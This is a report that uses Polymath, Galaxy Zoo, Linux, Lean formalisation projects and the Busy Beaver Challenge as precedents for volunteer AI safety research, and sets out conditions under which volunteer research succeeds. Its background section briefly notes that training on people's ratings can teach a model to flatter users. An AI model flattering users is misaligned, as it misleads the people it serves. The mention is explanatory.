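# Polymath, Citizen Science and Open-Source Software as Precedents for Volunteer AI Safety Research

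## What do Polymath, Galaxy Zoo and Linux have to do with AI safety?

Volunteer research is research open to people outside the organising institution, who work unpaid or for a small stipend or prize. Some of the best-known cases come from mathematics, astronomy and software. Several programmes now invite outsiders to do similar work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), and the older projects may offer evidence of how much such volunteers can achieve.

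A Polymath project is an attempt to solve a mathematical research problem through open online discussion. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the idea on his blog in 2009, and *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* by the physicist Michael Nielsen reprinted long excerpts with comments. Contributors read the discussion and add short comments, such as a half-formed idea, a useful fact or a reason why somebody else's approach will fail. Gowers asked people not to go away for two weeks and return with polished work. If the attempt succeeds, the participants publish the proof under a shared pseudonym with a link to the whole discussion. The first project, Polymath1, found a new proof of a theorem in combinatorics.

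In citizen science, members of the public collect, classify or analyse scientific data. A visitor to Galaxy Zoo, a website that astronomers opened in 2007, looks at a photograph of a galaxy and answers simple questions about its shape, such as whether it has spiral arms. The astronomers combine the answers into a catalogue of nearly a million galaxies.

Anyone may read, copy and change the code of open-source software. Linux, which Linus Torvalds began in 1991, is the core of an operating system and shares a computer's processor and memory among all the other programs. A contributor writes a change, often a very small one, and sends it to a maintainer, who can accept or reject it. The product is a working system that thousands of people keep repairing and extending.

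### Language models and the study of their safety

A language model is a program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting the millions or billions of numbers inside the program, called weights, to improve its predictions. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The weights are not set by hand, and no one can tell what the model will do in a new situation simply by reading them. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models.

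Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is hard partly because training rewards what developers can measure, which may differ from what they want. For example, if people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a model trained on those ratings may flatter users.

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model and how that produces its behaviour. In one project from EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* for 2026, for example, participants write three versions of the same reasoning problem: one clean, one with a subtle hint and one with a misleading hint. They then compare the model's answers and written reasoning with its internal activity, to find out whether that activity can reveal a shortcut when the answer and reasoning look sound.

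Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail so that its developers can study the failure and fix it. A red-teamer might disguise a request for dangerous instructions as a scene from a play. A safety evaluation is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers run on different models to measure whether each can do something dangerous or how it tends to behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, recommends such tests as one layer of risk management. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, those running them include model developers, academics and government institutes, and they have lacked shared standards of measurement.

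### Who volunteers in AI safety

EleutherAI, a research organisation that works largely through a public chat server, runs a five-week online summer programme. It invites people with little research experience to work under a mentor. The time commitment for the 2026 projects ranged from 6 to 30 hours a week, and most projects required some skill in Python and the standard machine-learning libraries. Participants receive credit on any publication. EleutherAI organised the first edition, in 2025, with no budget. It expected about 100 applications, but more than 500 people applied, and it accepted 142.

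AI Safety Camp's *11th edition* ran online from January to April 2026. It offered 27 public projects and expected every collaborator to work 10 hours a week and join weekly meetings. *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual* required project leads to have some earlier research experience. The call for team members, *AI Safety Camp 11*, lists a wide range of safety projects. One team set out to learn when probes fail (a probe is a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of trouble). Another planned to simulate a market in permits for large training runs, and a third planned to start a YouTube channel.

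People further on in their careers can do policy research. The *Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce Summer 2026 cohort* sought senior and mid-career professionals to write papers and briefs in small teams for 8 hours a week over 12 weeks, and described the role as an unpaid fellowship.

Volunteers also write code. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes five-week cohorts in which 5 to 10 engineers, under one project manager, turned evaluations from published papers into programs that anyone can run. They added these programs to a public collection, Inspect Evals. The maintainers of Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* have since limited code changes to contributors they approve in advance, but anyone may report a faulty evaluation and upload records that show the fault.

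Much of the volunteering in AI safety is not research. *Volunteer projects* (2026), a page on the website AISafety.com, lists nearly forty projects, most of which need help with websites, news feeds, translation, outreach or networking. That work may well matter, but it has to be judged on different evidence from research. Unlike Galaxy Zoo, where anyone could classify galaxies, the camp, the taskforce and the summer programme all choose among applicants.

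Pay distinguishes volunteers from fellows and employees. MATS's *Summer 2026* programme matched 120 fellows with 100 mentors and advertised a stipend of $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,250 a week, plus $12,000 for computing. A person can live on that stipend for a summer, so MATS fellows are closer to junior researchers on short contracts than to volunteers. AI Safety Camp had no money for stipends when it invited project leads. In a funding request, it had proposed paying each team member $1,000 if it raised enough, but that is only about $70 a week over 14 weeks, so they would still be volunteers. Employees of an AI company or a government institute draw a salary, work on what their employer needs, and may have access to models and records that outsiders never see. Open-source projects can include both volunteers and employees. UK AISI counts more than 240 contributors to Inspect, the testing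 software on which Inspect Evals runs, but they include staff of AI companies and other institutes, so the figure doesn't show how many are volunteers.

### Benkler's three conditions

Whether someone with eight spare hours a week can take on a research problem depends largely on how the work divides. *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, by the law professor Yochai Benkler (2002), is the classic treatment of that question. Ronald Coase had explained in 1937 that firms exist because using a market has costs, such as making and enforcing contracts, and people work under a manager when these exceed the costs of management. Free software was a puzzle under this theory because most of the programmers who built it had neither a boss nor prices to guide what they worked on. Benkler called their arrangement peer production.

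He argued that whether peer production can handle a job depends on three properties of the work, not on its total size or complexity. If a project needs thousands of hours and fifteen thousand people turn up, each has little to do, and people need very little reason to give five minutes.

One is modularity, which is how far a project splits into parts that people can work on without waiting for the other parts or understanding them. Modularity lets contributors choose what to work on and when.

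Another is granularity, the size of the smallest useful contribution, in time and skill. The larger that minimum, the fewer people will take part. Benkler's example is NASA's Clickworkers, an early citizen-science site where visitors marked craters on maps of Mars. Each marking took minutes, more than 85,000 people visited in six months, and one-time contributors did 37% of the work. Benkler thinks most pieces should be small, but some should be larger so that the most motivated people have more to do.

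Open-source software has such a mixture. Nielsen cites a study in which the number of contributions that change *l* lines of code falls roughly as *l* to the power −1.13. Ten-line changes are therefore about 13 times rarer than one-line changes, but because each is ten times as long, they supply about three-quarters as many lines in total. There are far more possible sizes above ten lines than below, so the larger contributions still account for most of the code. Nielsen guessed that the small ones matter for momentum and morale.

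The third property is integration cost, the work needed to combine accepted contributions into one result. Benkler used "integration" more broadly, to include quality control against incompetent or malicious work. In Clickworkers, a program both combined contributions and controlled their quality by averaging many people's markings of the same crater. Other projects rely on merging software, shared norms, volunteers who edit one another's work, or a small hierarchy that only integrates contributions. Integration cost also limits how fine the granularity can be, because a contribution is not worth having if the work of fitting it in outweighs what it adds.

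An encyclopedia and a novel of the same length differ on all three counts. When Benkler wrote, Wikipedia was about 18 months old, and some 2,000 volunteers had produced roughly 30,000 articles. The author of the article on copyright did not need to have read the one on chimpanzees, and a reader who knew one missing date could add only that. Integration relied mostly on links between articles, a shared rule of neutrality, and the ability of any participant to edit out breaches of that rule. In a novel, later chapters depend on what happened in earlier ones, so a stranger has to read the book before improving it. Even if every chapter is good, someone must still make them read like one story.

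Benkler expected novels to be difficult to write through peer production for this reason, but he knew of a partial exception. On a site called *The Company Therapist*, contributors wrote short documents for the files of an imaginary practice, such as a patient's interview notes or a therapist's comments. The organisers had made fiction modular by choosing a form made up of separate documents. Researchers may be able to redesign a problem in the same way, but they would then be answering a somewhat different question.

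### Two further conditions for research

In research, checking a contribution should be considered separately from integrating it, because a contribution that fits in easily can still take a lot of work to check. Suppose a volunteer adds an evaluation whose scoring rule contains a mistake. The code merges cleanly and the evaluation runs, but it returns a wrong number for every model. An encyclopedia editor can check a doubtful claim against a published source, but a new research result has no such source, and sometimes the only way to check it is to do the work again. One of EleutherAI's 2026 projects set out to repeat an experiment on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features, because a later study had reached different results. The plan called for one or two people, each working at least 15 hours a week for five weeks, or at least 75 hours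 in total.

The other addition is access to the materials. In a 2009 *Nature* article, excerpted in Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009), Gowers and Nielsen thought that open collaboration could spread to fields such as theoretical physics and computer science, where people can share the raw materials online, but that experimental work would be harder to open because laboratory equipment is difficult to share. AI research includes both cases. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with a suitable computer can download the models and examine their insides; several of EleutherAI's interpretability projects use small models of this kind. Other developers keep the weights to themselves but let outsiders send text to a model and read the reply. Computing power is also a constraint, as the $12,000 that MATS sets aside for each fellow suggests.

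With these additions, a task suits volunteer research to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Modularity: people can work on one part without waiting for or understanding the others.
2. Fine granularity: the smallest useful contribution takes little time and skill.
3. Low integration cost: combining the accepted contributions into one result takes little work.
4. Low checking cost: telling whether a contribution is correct takes little work.
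5. Access: volunteers can get hold of the models, data, tools and computing power that the task requires.

All five conditions are matters of degree, and an organiser can often improve one by weakening another. Cutting a task into smaller pieces brings in more people but may leave more to reassemble. Giving the same item to several people makes errors easier to catch but takes more labour. The conditions don't cover whether a task is worth doing, which somebody has to judge separately.

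This report examines whether methods that worked for mathematics, astronomy and software can produce useful AI safety research, not whether they benefit the participants. Participants in EleutherAI's 2025 programme reported that it helped them win other fellowships or find jobs. That is a good reason to run such a programme, but a programme can train people well and still produce few results that anyone uses.

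## How did Polymath solve research problems in public, and why did it stay small?

In the 2009 post that Nielsen reprinted, Gowers asked whether a crowd could do better on a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks". People usually tackle such a problem alone or with one or two colleagues. Mathematicians already had ways to share out more modular work. For example, thousands of home computers had searched for large prime numbers in their idle time.

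Gowers had two reasons to think a large collaboration might work. Solving a problem sometimes takes a lucky idea, and a larger group is more likely to have one. Different people also know different things. Someone working alone can take weeks to discover that a conjecture is false, while a person who has seen it before can say so at once. Gowers thought the method would suit moderately well-known problems. Few people would share a good idea about the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and hardly anyone would work on a very minor question.

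### The rules and the blog

Gowers wanted half-formed ideas, so in his ground rules he welcomed "stupid" comments and asked people to use that word only about themselves. If someone worked out a technical argument in full, Gowers wanted it ideally to end in a short statement that others could use without understanding the proof. He hoped the group would solve the problem without any one person having to think very hard.

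Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, studied how the participants worked. Gowers had asked them not to post anything that required calculations on paper, but they treated this as a guideline and sometimes broke it. A bigger problem was that the blog showed comments in order of arrival, whatever their topic, so several lines of argument were mixed together. Participants kept order by writing summaries, some of a whole line of attack and some of a few scattered remarks. In the Polymath projects generally, the host opened a new post after roughly a hundred comments, with a summary of progress. Nielsen also set up a wiki for background material, though Barany thinks the group could have used it more.

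### Polymath1 and the density Hales-Jewett theorem

For the first experiment, Gowers chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which he compared in Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* to playing noughts and crosses alone and trying to lose. On the ordinary three-by-three board, the aim is to mark as many squares as you can without completing a line. The theorem concerns only "combinatorial" lines. *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* gives the rule that all the coordinates that change along such a line must change in the same direction. Rows, columns and the diagonal (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) count. The other diagonal doesn't, because one coordinate rises while the other falls. If you leave out (1,1), (2,3) and (3,2), you can mark the other six squares without completing a combinatorial line.

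A three-dimensional board has 27 squares, a ten-dimensional one has 59,049, and the number of lines grows even faster. According to the theorem, the share of squares you can mark without completing a line shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions rises. The same is true of boards with more than three squares to a side.

Mathematicians had proved the theorem in 1991, but the only proof used advanced tools from another branch of mathematics. Gowers wanted an elementary proof for boards with three squares to a side or, failing that, an explanation of why his suggested approach could not work. He put the chance of even this modest success at "substantially less than 100%".

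The discussion opened on 1 February 2009. According to MAA (2009), the first replies came from the mathematician Jozsef Solymosi, an Arizona school teacher named Jason Dyer, and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who, like Gowers, had won the Fields Medal. About six weeks later, Gowers announced that the problem was "probably solved". Nielsen (2009) reported in *The Polymath project* that participants had by then written more than 1,000 mathematical comments on the blogs of Gowers and Tao. They also appeared to have proved the full theorem, by a different route from the one Gowers proposed.

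Writing up the proof took closer to six months than six weeks, partly because the argument was scattered across hundreds of comments. Short, informal contributions had made it easy to join in, but whoever wrote the paper had to do a lot of work to combine them. The group published under the name D.H.J. Polymath, after the initials of the theorem.

### Why the counts of contributors differ

Estimates of how many people solved the problem run from six to more than two dozen. In *update on the polymath project*, Nielsen counted about 14 people who had made substantive mathematical contributions after the first week. After seven weeks he counted 23 on a timeline of notable advances that participants had compiled on the wiki. The wiki had only 11 registered contributors, though others edited it anonymously. MAA's figure of more than two dozen covers everyone who wrote the project's 800 or so "substantive"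 comments. Scientific American reported that six professional mathematicians did most of the work, and Gowers wrote that he had expected dozens of contributors but the number "settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

These figures are consistent because the timeline includes anyone who supplied one useful idea, whereas Gowers was describing the people who stayed. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, found both patterns in the project's data. A small percentage of users wrote most of the content, yet almost every user contributed something highly influential. So the six regulars would probably have missed some important ideas without the others, but the 23 contributors did far less work than 23 regulars would have.

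Nielsen thought it too early to call the project small. Six months after Torvalds announced Linux, the Linux mailing list had 196 people, most of them only watching. Nielsen thought later projects could grow, perhaps by broadening their goals as Linux had. But when Polymath8 began four years later, with a more famous problem and an established method, it had "perhaps a dozen or two active participants", by Tao's estimate.

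### Polymath8 and the gap between primes

Prime numbers become rarer as they get larger, but mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs differ by only two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved this, but in May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved the weaker result that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70,000,000. This was the first finite bound established without relying on an unproved assumption. Zhang noted that his bound was not the best possible and left improving it to others.

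*The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014) gives the fullest account of what followed, with descriptions of the project by ten participants and onlookers. The way Zhang's bound arises helps explain how participants could share the work. In outline, he used a pattern of *k* whole numbers, such as 0, 2, 6, that can slide along the number line. The pattern must be "admissible", which means that for every prime *p*, its members leave at least one possible remainder unused when divided by *p*. The pattern 0, 2, 4 fails because its members leave remainders 0, 2 and 1 on division by 3, so wherever you slide it, one of the three numbers is a multiple of 3. Zhang showed that if *k* is large enough, an admissible pattern will contain at least two primes in infinitely many positions. Those two primes can be no further apart than the ends of the pattern.

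One can therefore lower the bound either by proving that a smaller *k* is enough or by finding a narrower pattern for the same *k*. Zhang's *k* was 3,500,000. People began with the easier task of narrowing the pattern, which required only the first two pages of his paper, and then worked backwards into the proof.

| Bound on the gap | *k* | Source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 70,000,000 | 3,500,000 | Zhang's original proof |
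| 59,470,640 | 3,500,000 | Narrower patterns, with some help from a computer |
| 48,112,378 | 2,947,442 | A numerical recalculation of *k* |
| about 390,000 | 34,429 | A better choice of function in the step that yields *k* |
| about 280,000 | 26,024 | Better constants from a preprint by Janos Pintz, after the group had corrected its arithmetic |
| 4,680 | 632 | New estimates of how primes are distributed |

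By mid-June the participants had formed five groups, which Tao compared to a factory production line. Two groups worked on estimates of how evenly primes are spread, one on those Zhang had called Type I and Type II, the other on Type III. A third combined these estimates into a single statement about the distribution of primes. The fourth used that statement to find a value of *k*, and the fifth looked for the narrowest pattern of that size. When the first group improved a Type I estimate, the third, fourth and fifth could use the improvement in turn to get a smaller upper bound on the gap. For several weeks this happened almost daily.

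Groups usually passed each other a number or a short mathematical statement, much as Gowers had recommended for technical work. Someone looking for narrow patterns needed to know *k* but not how others had arrived at it. Participants later automated parts of this process with a few lines of code and a public database of the narrowest known patterns. The first paper was 163 pages long, compared with 53 for Zhang's, and no one had needed to understand all of it while the research was under way.

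Polymath8 therefore addressed a slightly different question from the one Gowers had asked, because its problem split into parts once the participants understood Zhang's proof well enough to see where to divide it. Polymath1 is better evidence on problems that do not split, since its organisers deliberately kept everyone working on the same problem.

### The attraction of a public record

Tao had not planned to take part. He was busy with a project that he expected to last months or years, and after each improvement he posted, he meant to return to it. But the bound was public, and "with just ten minutes of effort" he might briefly hold the world record. Small gains led him to read further into Zhang's paper in search of larger ones. Maynard, who joined later, found he could work on the problem in short bursts while travelling.

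Tao could contribute in ten minutes partly because of what he already knew. One of his first contributions was a quick calculation based on older work by Hensley and Richards on the same kind of pattern. The smallest useful contributions therefore took little time but often required a lot of skill. The search for narrow patterns was more accessible. Andrew Sutherland, a research scientist at MIT, knew little of Zhang's techniques but had experience with the kind of algorithms the search required, and he spent most of the summer on it. Wouter Castryck, a postdoctoral fellow, joined what he understood to be a programming challenge.

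Sutherland attributed the project's success to a famous problem, a clear measure of progress, parts that were more or less independent, and a very capable leader. He did not claim that every Polymath project needs all four.

The openness also brought in work that might otherwise have been lost. Philippe Michel and three colleagues realised that some of their earlier research could improve the Type III estimates. Michel thought that without Polymath8 they would very probably never have published such a technical improvement, and would have forgotten about it.

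The next big advance came from outside the project. James Maynard had avoided working too close to it because he did not want to compete with it. While revisiting an older idea of his own, he found a simpler method that lowered the bound to 600 in the autumn of 2013. His method did not need the new distribution estimates, which had been the hardest part of both Zhang's work and the project's. Tao had independently arrived at a similar idea, and the Polymath1 group had changed its approach halfway through, so Maynard's success does not show that crowds only refine methods that individuals invent. But a score that falls every day may keep people improving the current method for longer than they should.

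Maynard then joined a second phase. The group lowered the bound to 300 by running a faster version of his code on more powerful computers, then to 246 by refining the method. The participants stopped in May 2014 because further progress seemed to require enormous computation. They had also shown that if an unproved conjecture is true, the bound falls to 6, the width of the pattern 0, 2, 6.

Checking was slower. A computer can test whether a pattern is admissible, but somebody had to read the proofs. Emmanuel Kowalski, a professor at ETH Zurich, went through the first paper line by line and recomputed every constant. He found one minor mistake, and the journal's referees then found a few more. Kowalski thought this was a remarkably small number. He warned that a paper of similar length could contain serious errors if its authors were loosely organised, had not each mastered the whole argument,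 and lacked guidance as strong as Tao's. The later Equational Theories Project used software for much of this checking.

### The projects that stalled

Other Polymath projects did less well. Polymath4 looked for a faster way to find large primes without relying on chance. The participants published a modest partial result but did not beat the fastest known method. Polymath7 worked on the "hot spots" conjecture for acute triangles. Roughly, the conjecture is that as heat spreads through an insulated flat plate, the hottest and coldest points end up on its edge. The project stalled, although a mathematician later used some of its ideas, with permission, in his own paper.

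Polymath's retrospective gives two reasons why projects stopped after promising starts. The early ideas ran into obstacles that seemed insurmountable, and attention fell below critical mass. Each problem probably made the other worse. When nobody can see a small next step, someone with ten minutes to spare has nothing to post, and regulars have less reason to return to a quiet blog.

The mini-polymaths, in which people used the same format to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, had no such trouble. They solved every problem within 48 hours. According to *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013), participants could trust that a solution existed and required no advanced mathematics. People working on a research problem can't assume either of these things.

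### Why so few people took part

In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (2016), Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared comments from the mini-polymaths and the research projects. They found that a few people accounted for a substantially larger share of the activity in the research projects. Dozens of people had taken part in both, so the difference is less likely to be due to who took part. The difficulty of research is a natural explanation, but research projects also last weeks or months, which gives casual participants far more time to drift away.

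Keeping up with the discussion was hard even for professional mathematicians. Kloumann and colleagues found that the fastest exchanges took place in the research projects, although replies overall came faster in the Olympiad ones. At its peak, Polymath8 received about fifty comments a day. Gergely Harcos, a professor of mathematics, at first aimed only to read everything and found that challenging. Kowalski said he could rarely follow a free-for-all on a blog for more than a few days.

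Newcomers also couldn't easily skip to the important parts. Kloumann and colleagues asked graduate students in applied mathematics to pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The students did only about as well as a computer program, which did not do well itself. This helps explain why Cranshaw and Kittur found leadership so important in Polymath1, where someone who understood the whole discussion had to tell everyone else what progress had been made.

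Mistakes were public and permanent. Harcos posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false. He did not regret it, and Sutherland came to think that getting used to making mistakes in public was good for him. But colleagues told Pace Nielsen, an assistant professor at Brigham Young University, they were impressed by his bravery in taking part, which suggests some of them would not have. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate who followed the project with his classmates, stayed quiet because he felt they had nothing to contribute.

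Junior mathematicians also had to think about their careers. Gowers had argued that a public record would protect contributors, since anyone could look up who had said what. The record does show who had an idea first, but a hiring committee still has to judge how much a set of blog comments was worth. Both Maynard and Pace Nielsen accepted that they might get little credit. Harcos, who already had a permanent career, found that his part in Polymath8 got far more attention than his other work. Ten people wrote the retrospective and meant to sign it D.H.J. Polymath, but the journal asked for their real names.

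People without research posts could still be useful. Gowers told Scientific American that a teacher, a priest and a computing professional with a mathematics doctorate had made "genuinely useful" contributions to later projects. Inverse's *Dream Teams* quotes the teacher Jason Dyer, who had originally thought that no unsolved problem was approachable. Kittur told Inverse that Polymath had been "a bit of a perfect storm", at a time when people happened to be experimenting with new ways of collaborating online.

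Some organisers have since tried to make it easier to join. Nielsen suggested that mathematicians could keep a public list of problems of limited scope, like the bug lists of open-source projects, where a beginner can look for a fault small enough to fix. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus* uses AI to manage the discussion and contribute ideas. MIT PRIMES and the Art of Problem Solving launched CrowdMath in 2016 on the model of Polymath. Each year, according to *CrowdMath* (2026), its organisers pick a few unsolved questions, mostly in combinatorics and graph theory, that they think participants will find approachable.

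## What changed when software could check every contribution?

In a Polymath project, a moderator had to check everyone's work by hand, so more contributors meant more mistakes to find as well as more ideas. *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (Hartnett, 2026) reports that Tao concluded that collaboration on this scale would need a computer to do the checking. In 2023 he learned to use software that could do this.

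### How a proof assistant checks a stranger's work

A proof assistant is a program that checks a proof step by step. The author types the theorem and its proof in a special programming language, and the program reports an error wherever a step does not follow. Even obvious steps must be justified. When Tao translated one of his ten-page papers into the language of the proof assistant Lean, he had to look up a library result to show that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3. The translation took nearly a month, though he had hoped to finish in a week.

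*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) explains why nobody needs to trust the person or tool that produced a proof. Lean translates the proof into a much simpler language of basic logical steps. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks each step against the rules of logic and the theorems already established. If the contributor made a mistake, the kernel rejects the proof, so proofs from unknown contributors need no more checking than proofs from eminent mathematicians.

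A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Such bugs are rare, and the project guarded against them by running additional checkers. The maintainers also banned some of Lean's shortcuts because they rely on much more software than the kernel alone.

The more ordinary danger is that the author states a different theorem from the one they meant to prove. Suppose a volunteer wants to prove something about all sets of numbers, but writes a definition that only covers sets with one member. The proof may be correct but worthless. Lean cannot detect this, so somebody who understands the mathematics has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

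### The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa formalisation

In November 2023, Tao, Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners posted a proof of the polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa (PFR) conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture says that if adding the members of a set of numbers in pairs produces unusually few different totals, the set must have a regular structure. For example, adding two different numbers from 1 to 10 can give only 17 totals.

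Four days later, Tao invited volunteers to help him formalise the proof in Lean. They divided the proof into 13 sections and wrote a "blueprint", a document in ordinary mathematical language that lists every definition and lemma (a small result used in proving a larger one). A lemma in a mathematics paper might take 20 lines to prove, but Tao cut these down to about five lines each. On 22 November he posted a list of 22 lemmas and asked people to claim them by replying. By the end of the month he had more volunteers than tasks. He posted one more small job, and someone finished it in 46 minutes.

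The project took about three weeks, and Tao wrote little of the code. He took this as a sign that mathematicians could lead such projects without being expert Lean programmers. Johan Commelin, who directs Lean's mathematical library, replied that Tao had received so much help because the project was high-profile. Commelin also doubted that this kind of work would help young mathematicians find jobs, and Tao offered to mention it in letters of reference.

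The PFR volunteers were translating an existing proof, so Tao could list the tasks in advance. His next project applied the method to questions nobody had answered.

### Laws, implications and 22 million questions

Tao announced the Equational Theories Project on his blog on 25 September 2024. It concerns operations that combine two things into a third, as addition does with numbers. The symbol ◇ stands for any such operation. An equational law is an equation that must hold for all values of its letters. For example, the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, is true of addition but not of subtraction. One law implies another if every operation that obeys the first also obeys the second.

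For example, the law x = x ◇ y implies the law x = x ◇ x. The first holds for every y, so it holds when y is x. A single counterexample is enough to show that the reverse is false. Let x ◇ y be the average of x and y. The average of any number with itself is that number, so x = x ◇ x holds. But the average of 4 and 6 is 5, so x = x ◇ y fails.

The project covered the 4,694 simplest laws, those that use the operation at most four times. Each might imply any of the other 4,693, so there were 22,028,942 possible implications to prove or disprove.

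The participants formalised 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations, and the rest of the 22 million answers follow from these. If law A implies law B and B implies law C, then A implies C. If A implies B but not C, then B cannot imply C, because A would then imply C as well. Swapping the left and right sides of every ◇ in both laws also gives another implication, which is true exactly when the original is.

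These rules save a lot of work. Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 are equivalent to x = y, which means that any two elements are the same. Only a set with a single member can obey such a law, and every law holds in that set. Each of the 1,496 therefore implies every other law on the list, so proving that a law implies x = y also proves the rest of its implications. Together, the 1,496 laws account for about 86% of the roughly 8.2 million true implications.

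Participants could also refute many implications at once. A multiplication table can describe an operation on a small set, and a program can test that table against all 4,694 laws. A table that obeys 1,000 laws and breaks the other 3,694 refutes almost 3.7 million implications. Using 524 tables for sets of at most four members, the participants refuted more than 13 million of the 13.9 million false implications.

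In the last stage, ordinary programs outside Lean worked out the full set of answers from the formalised ones. Bolan and colleagues think Lean could in principle do this too.

The easy answers came quickly. In *Thoughts and impressions thread* (Tao, 2024), a public diary of the project, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini reported 19,000 automatically generated proofs two days after the launch, and 54,000 just over an hour later. By 16 October, only 362 questions remained. Settling those and finishing the formal proofs took until 14 April 2025. About two dozen refutations needed their own delicate constructions, and the hardest took several contributors several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

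### From task to accepted proof

In the PFR project, Tao had kept the task list himself. People claimed lemmas in a chat thread, and he recorded who had taken each one and who had given one up. He started the new project in the same way, but within three days he was calling the job "extraordinarily time-consuming". Shreyas Srinivas, one of the participants, suggested the kind of task board that software teams use. The workflow then had five steps:

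1. An organiser posted a task, sometimes at a contributor's suggestion.
2. A contributor claimed it by leaving a comment. A script made sure that only one person could hold the task at a time.
3. The contributor wrote the proof and submitted it as a proposed change to the shared code.
4. Lean and the other checkers ran automatically, and a reviewer read the submission.
5. If there were no problems, a maintainer merged the change and the board marked the task as complete.

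The board gave the organisers more time to review work and help people who were stuck. The mathematicians formalising Fermat's Last Theorem have since adopted this method.

Maintainers still had to write the basic definitions, look after the scripts and welcome newcomers. A faulty script could fill the task list with pointless conjectures, an error that Lean's proof checking would not detect. Bolan and colleagues regret starting with too few maintainers, because reviews suffered and some poor design choices became hard to undo. For instance, the volunteers developed a piece of theory before realising that Lean's library already contained it. In terms of the five conditions, the effort of checking a proof fell almost to zero, but the organisers still needed people's time for everything around it.

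Srinivas also noticed that quick workers took most of the tasks before slower ones could start. Tao hoped that harder tasks would suit people who preferred to take their time.

### Why the project worked

Bolan and colleagues credit a clear goal with a definite end. Anyone could see on the project's dashboard how many implications were still unknown, much as Polymath8's participants could watch the bound fall. They also credit modularity. A contributor could apply one technique to a few hundred laws without understanding anyone else's work or asking permission. The paper reports more than fifty contributors, at least twice as many as were active in Polymath8.

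The project needed little specialist knowledge. The PFR volunteers had spent much of their first week formalising the basics of entropy, a measure of uncertainty, before they could make progress on the proof. In this project the basic definitions took very little time, so people without graduate training in mathematics and mathematicians who had never used Lean could both help.

The questions also varied greatly in difficulty. An idea that failed on the hardest implications might still settle thousands of easier ones and earn its contributor credit for them, whereas a failed idea in most research leaves little to show for it. By the time only hard questions remained, the group had many techniques to try on them.

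This is the participants' own explanation, and they had no comparable project without these features to test it against. But it fits the Polymath projects that stalled, which had no such supply of small next steps.

### A stubborn case and a small role for language models

During the project, the participants also set out to answer the same questions for finite sets only. They settled everything except one implication and its mirror image. They don't know whether the law x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) implies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x on every finite set. The implication is false for infinite sets, and the group suspects it is false for finite ones too, but nobody has found a finite counterexample.

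Their attempts looked a lot like Polymath. In *FINITE* (Tao, 2024), a discussion thread that Tao opened in December, Jose Brox posted a computer-generated proof that worked under an extra assumption. About eight hours later, Matthew Bolan and Tao had extracted a short argument from it, which showed that a counterexample must contain some x for which no y satisfies y ◇ x = x. That narrowed the search, but *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026) still listed the question as open in March 2026. Lean can check a proof once somebody has one, but the group lacked an idea, and this question did not split into smaller ones.

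The public large language models of the time helped mainly with code for the project's websites and with completing lines of Lean, although some participants had hoped they would write many of the proofs. ChatGPT once suggested a set of rules for simplifying expressions under a particular law, and after participants verified the rules, they settled every implication from that law. On the hard cases, the models suggested nothing useful that people had not already thought of.

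Automated theorem provers, which search for a proof by applying logical rules systematically, did far more. They found enough proofs to generate all the true implications. Contributors wrote code to translate the results into Lean, and *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) reuses that code for a related problem.

The participants also trained a small neural network to predict whether one law implies another. Its accuracy was 99.7%, so about 66,000 of its answers to the 22 million questions would be wrong, with no indication of which ones. A Lean proof confirms that each answer it covers is correct.

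### The Busy Beaver Challenge

The Equational Theories Project used the proof assistant Lean from the beginning. The Busy Beaver Challenge, which began two years earlier, adopted a proof assistant only near the end, so its earlier work shows what a similar crowd did without one.

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a short table of rules. Some machines stop and others run forever. The fifth Busy Beaver value is the largest number of steps that a machine with five internal states and two symbols can take before it stops, starting from a blank tape. In 1989, two researchers found a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this was the record meant showing that every other such machine either stops within that many steps or never stops. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and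 colleagues, 2025) puts the number of machines to examine at 181,385,789, excluding duplicates and irrelevant variants.

Earlier researchers had struggled to make such work checkable. In his 1983 proof of the fourth value, Allen Brady settled the last cases by examining long printouts until he was satisfied that the machines would never stop. In 2003, Georgi Georgiev published a program that left only 43 five-state machines unresolved, but its roughly 6,000 lines of code had no documentation, so others could not easily tell whether it was right.

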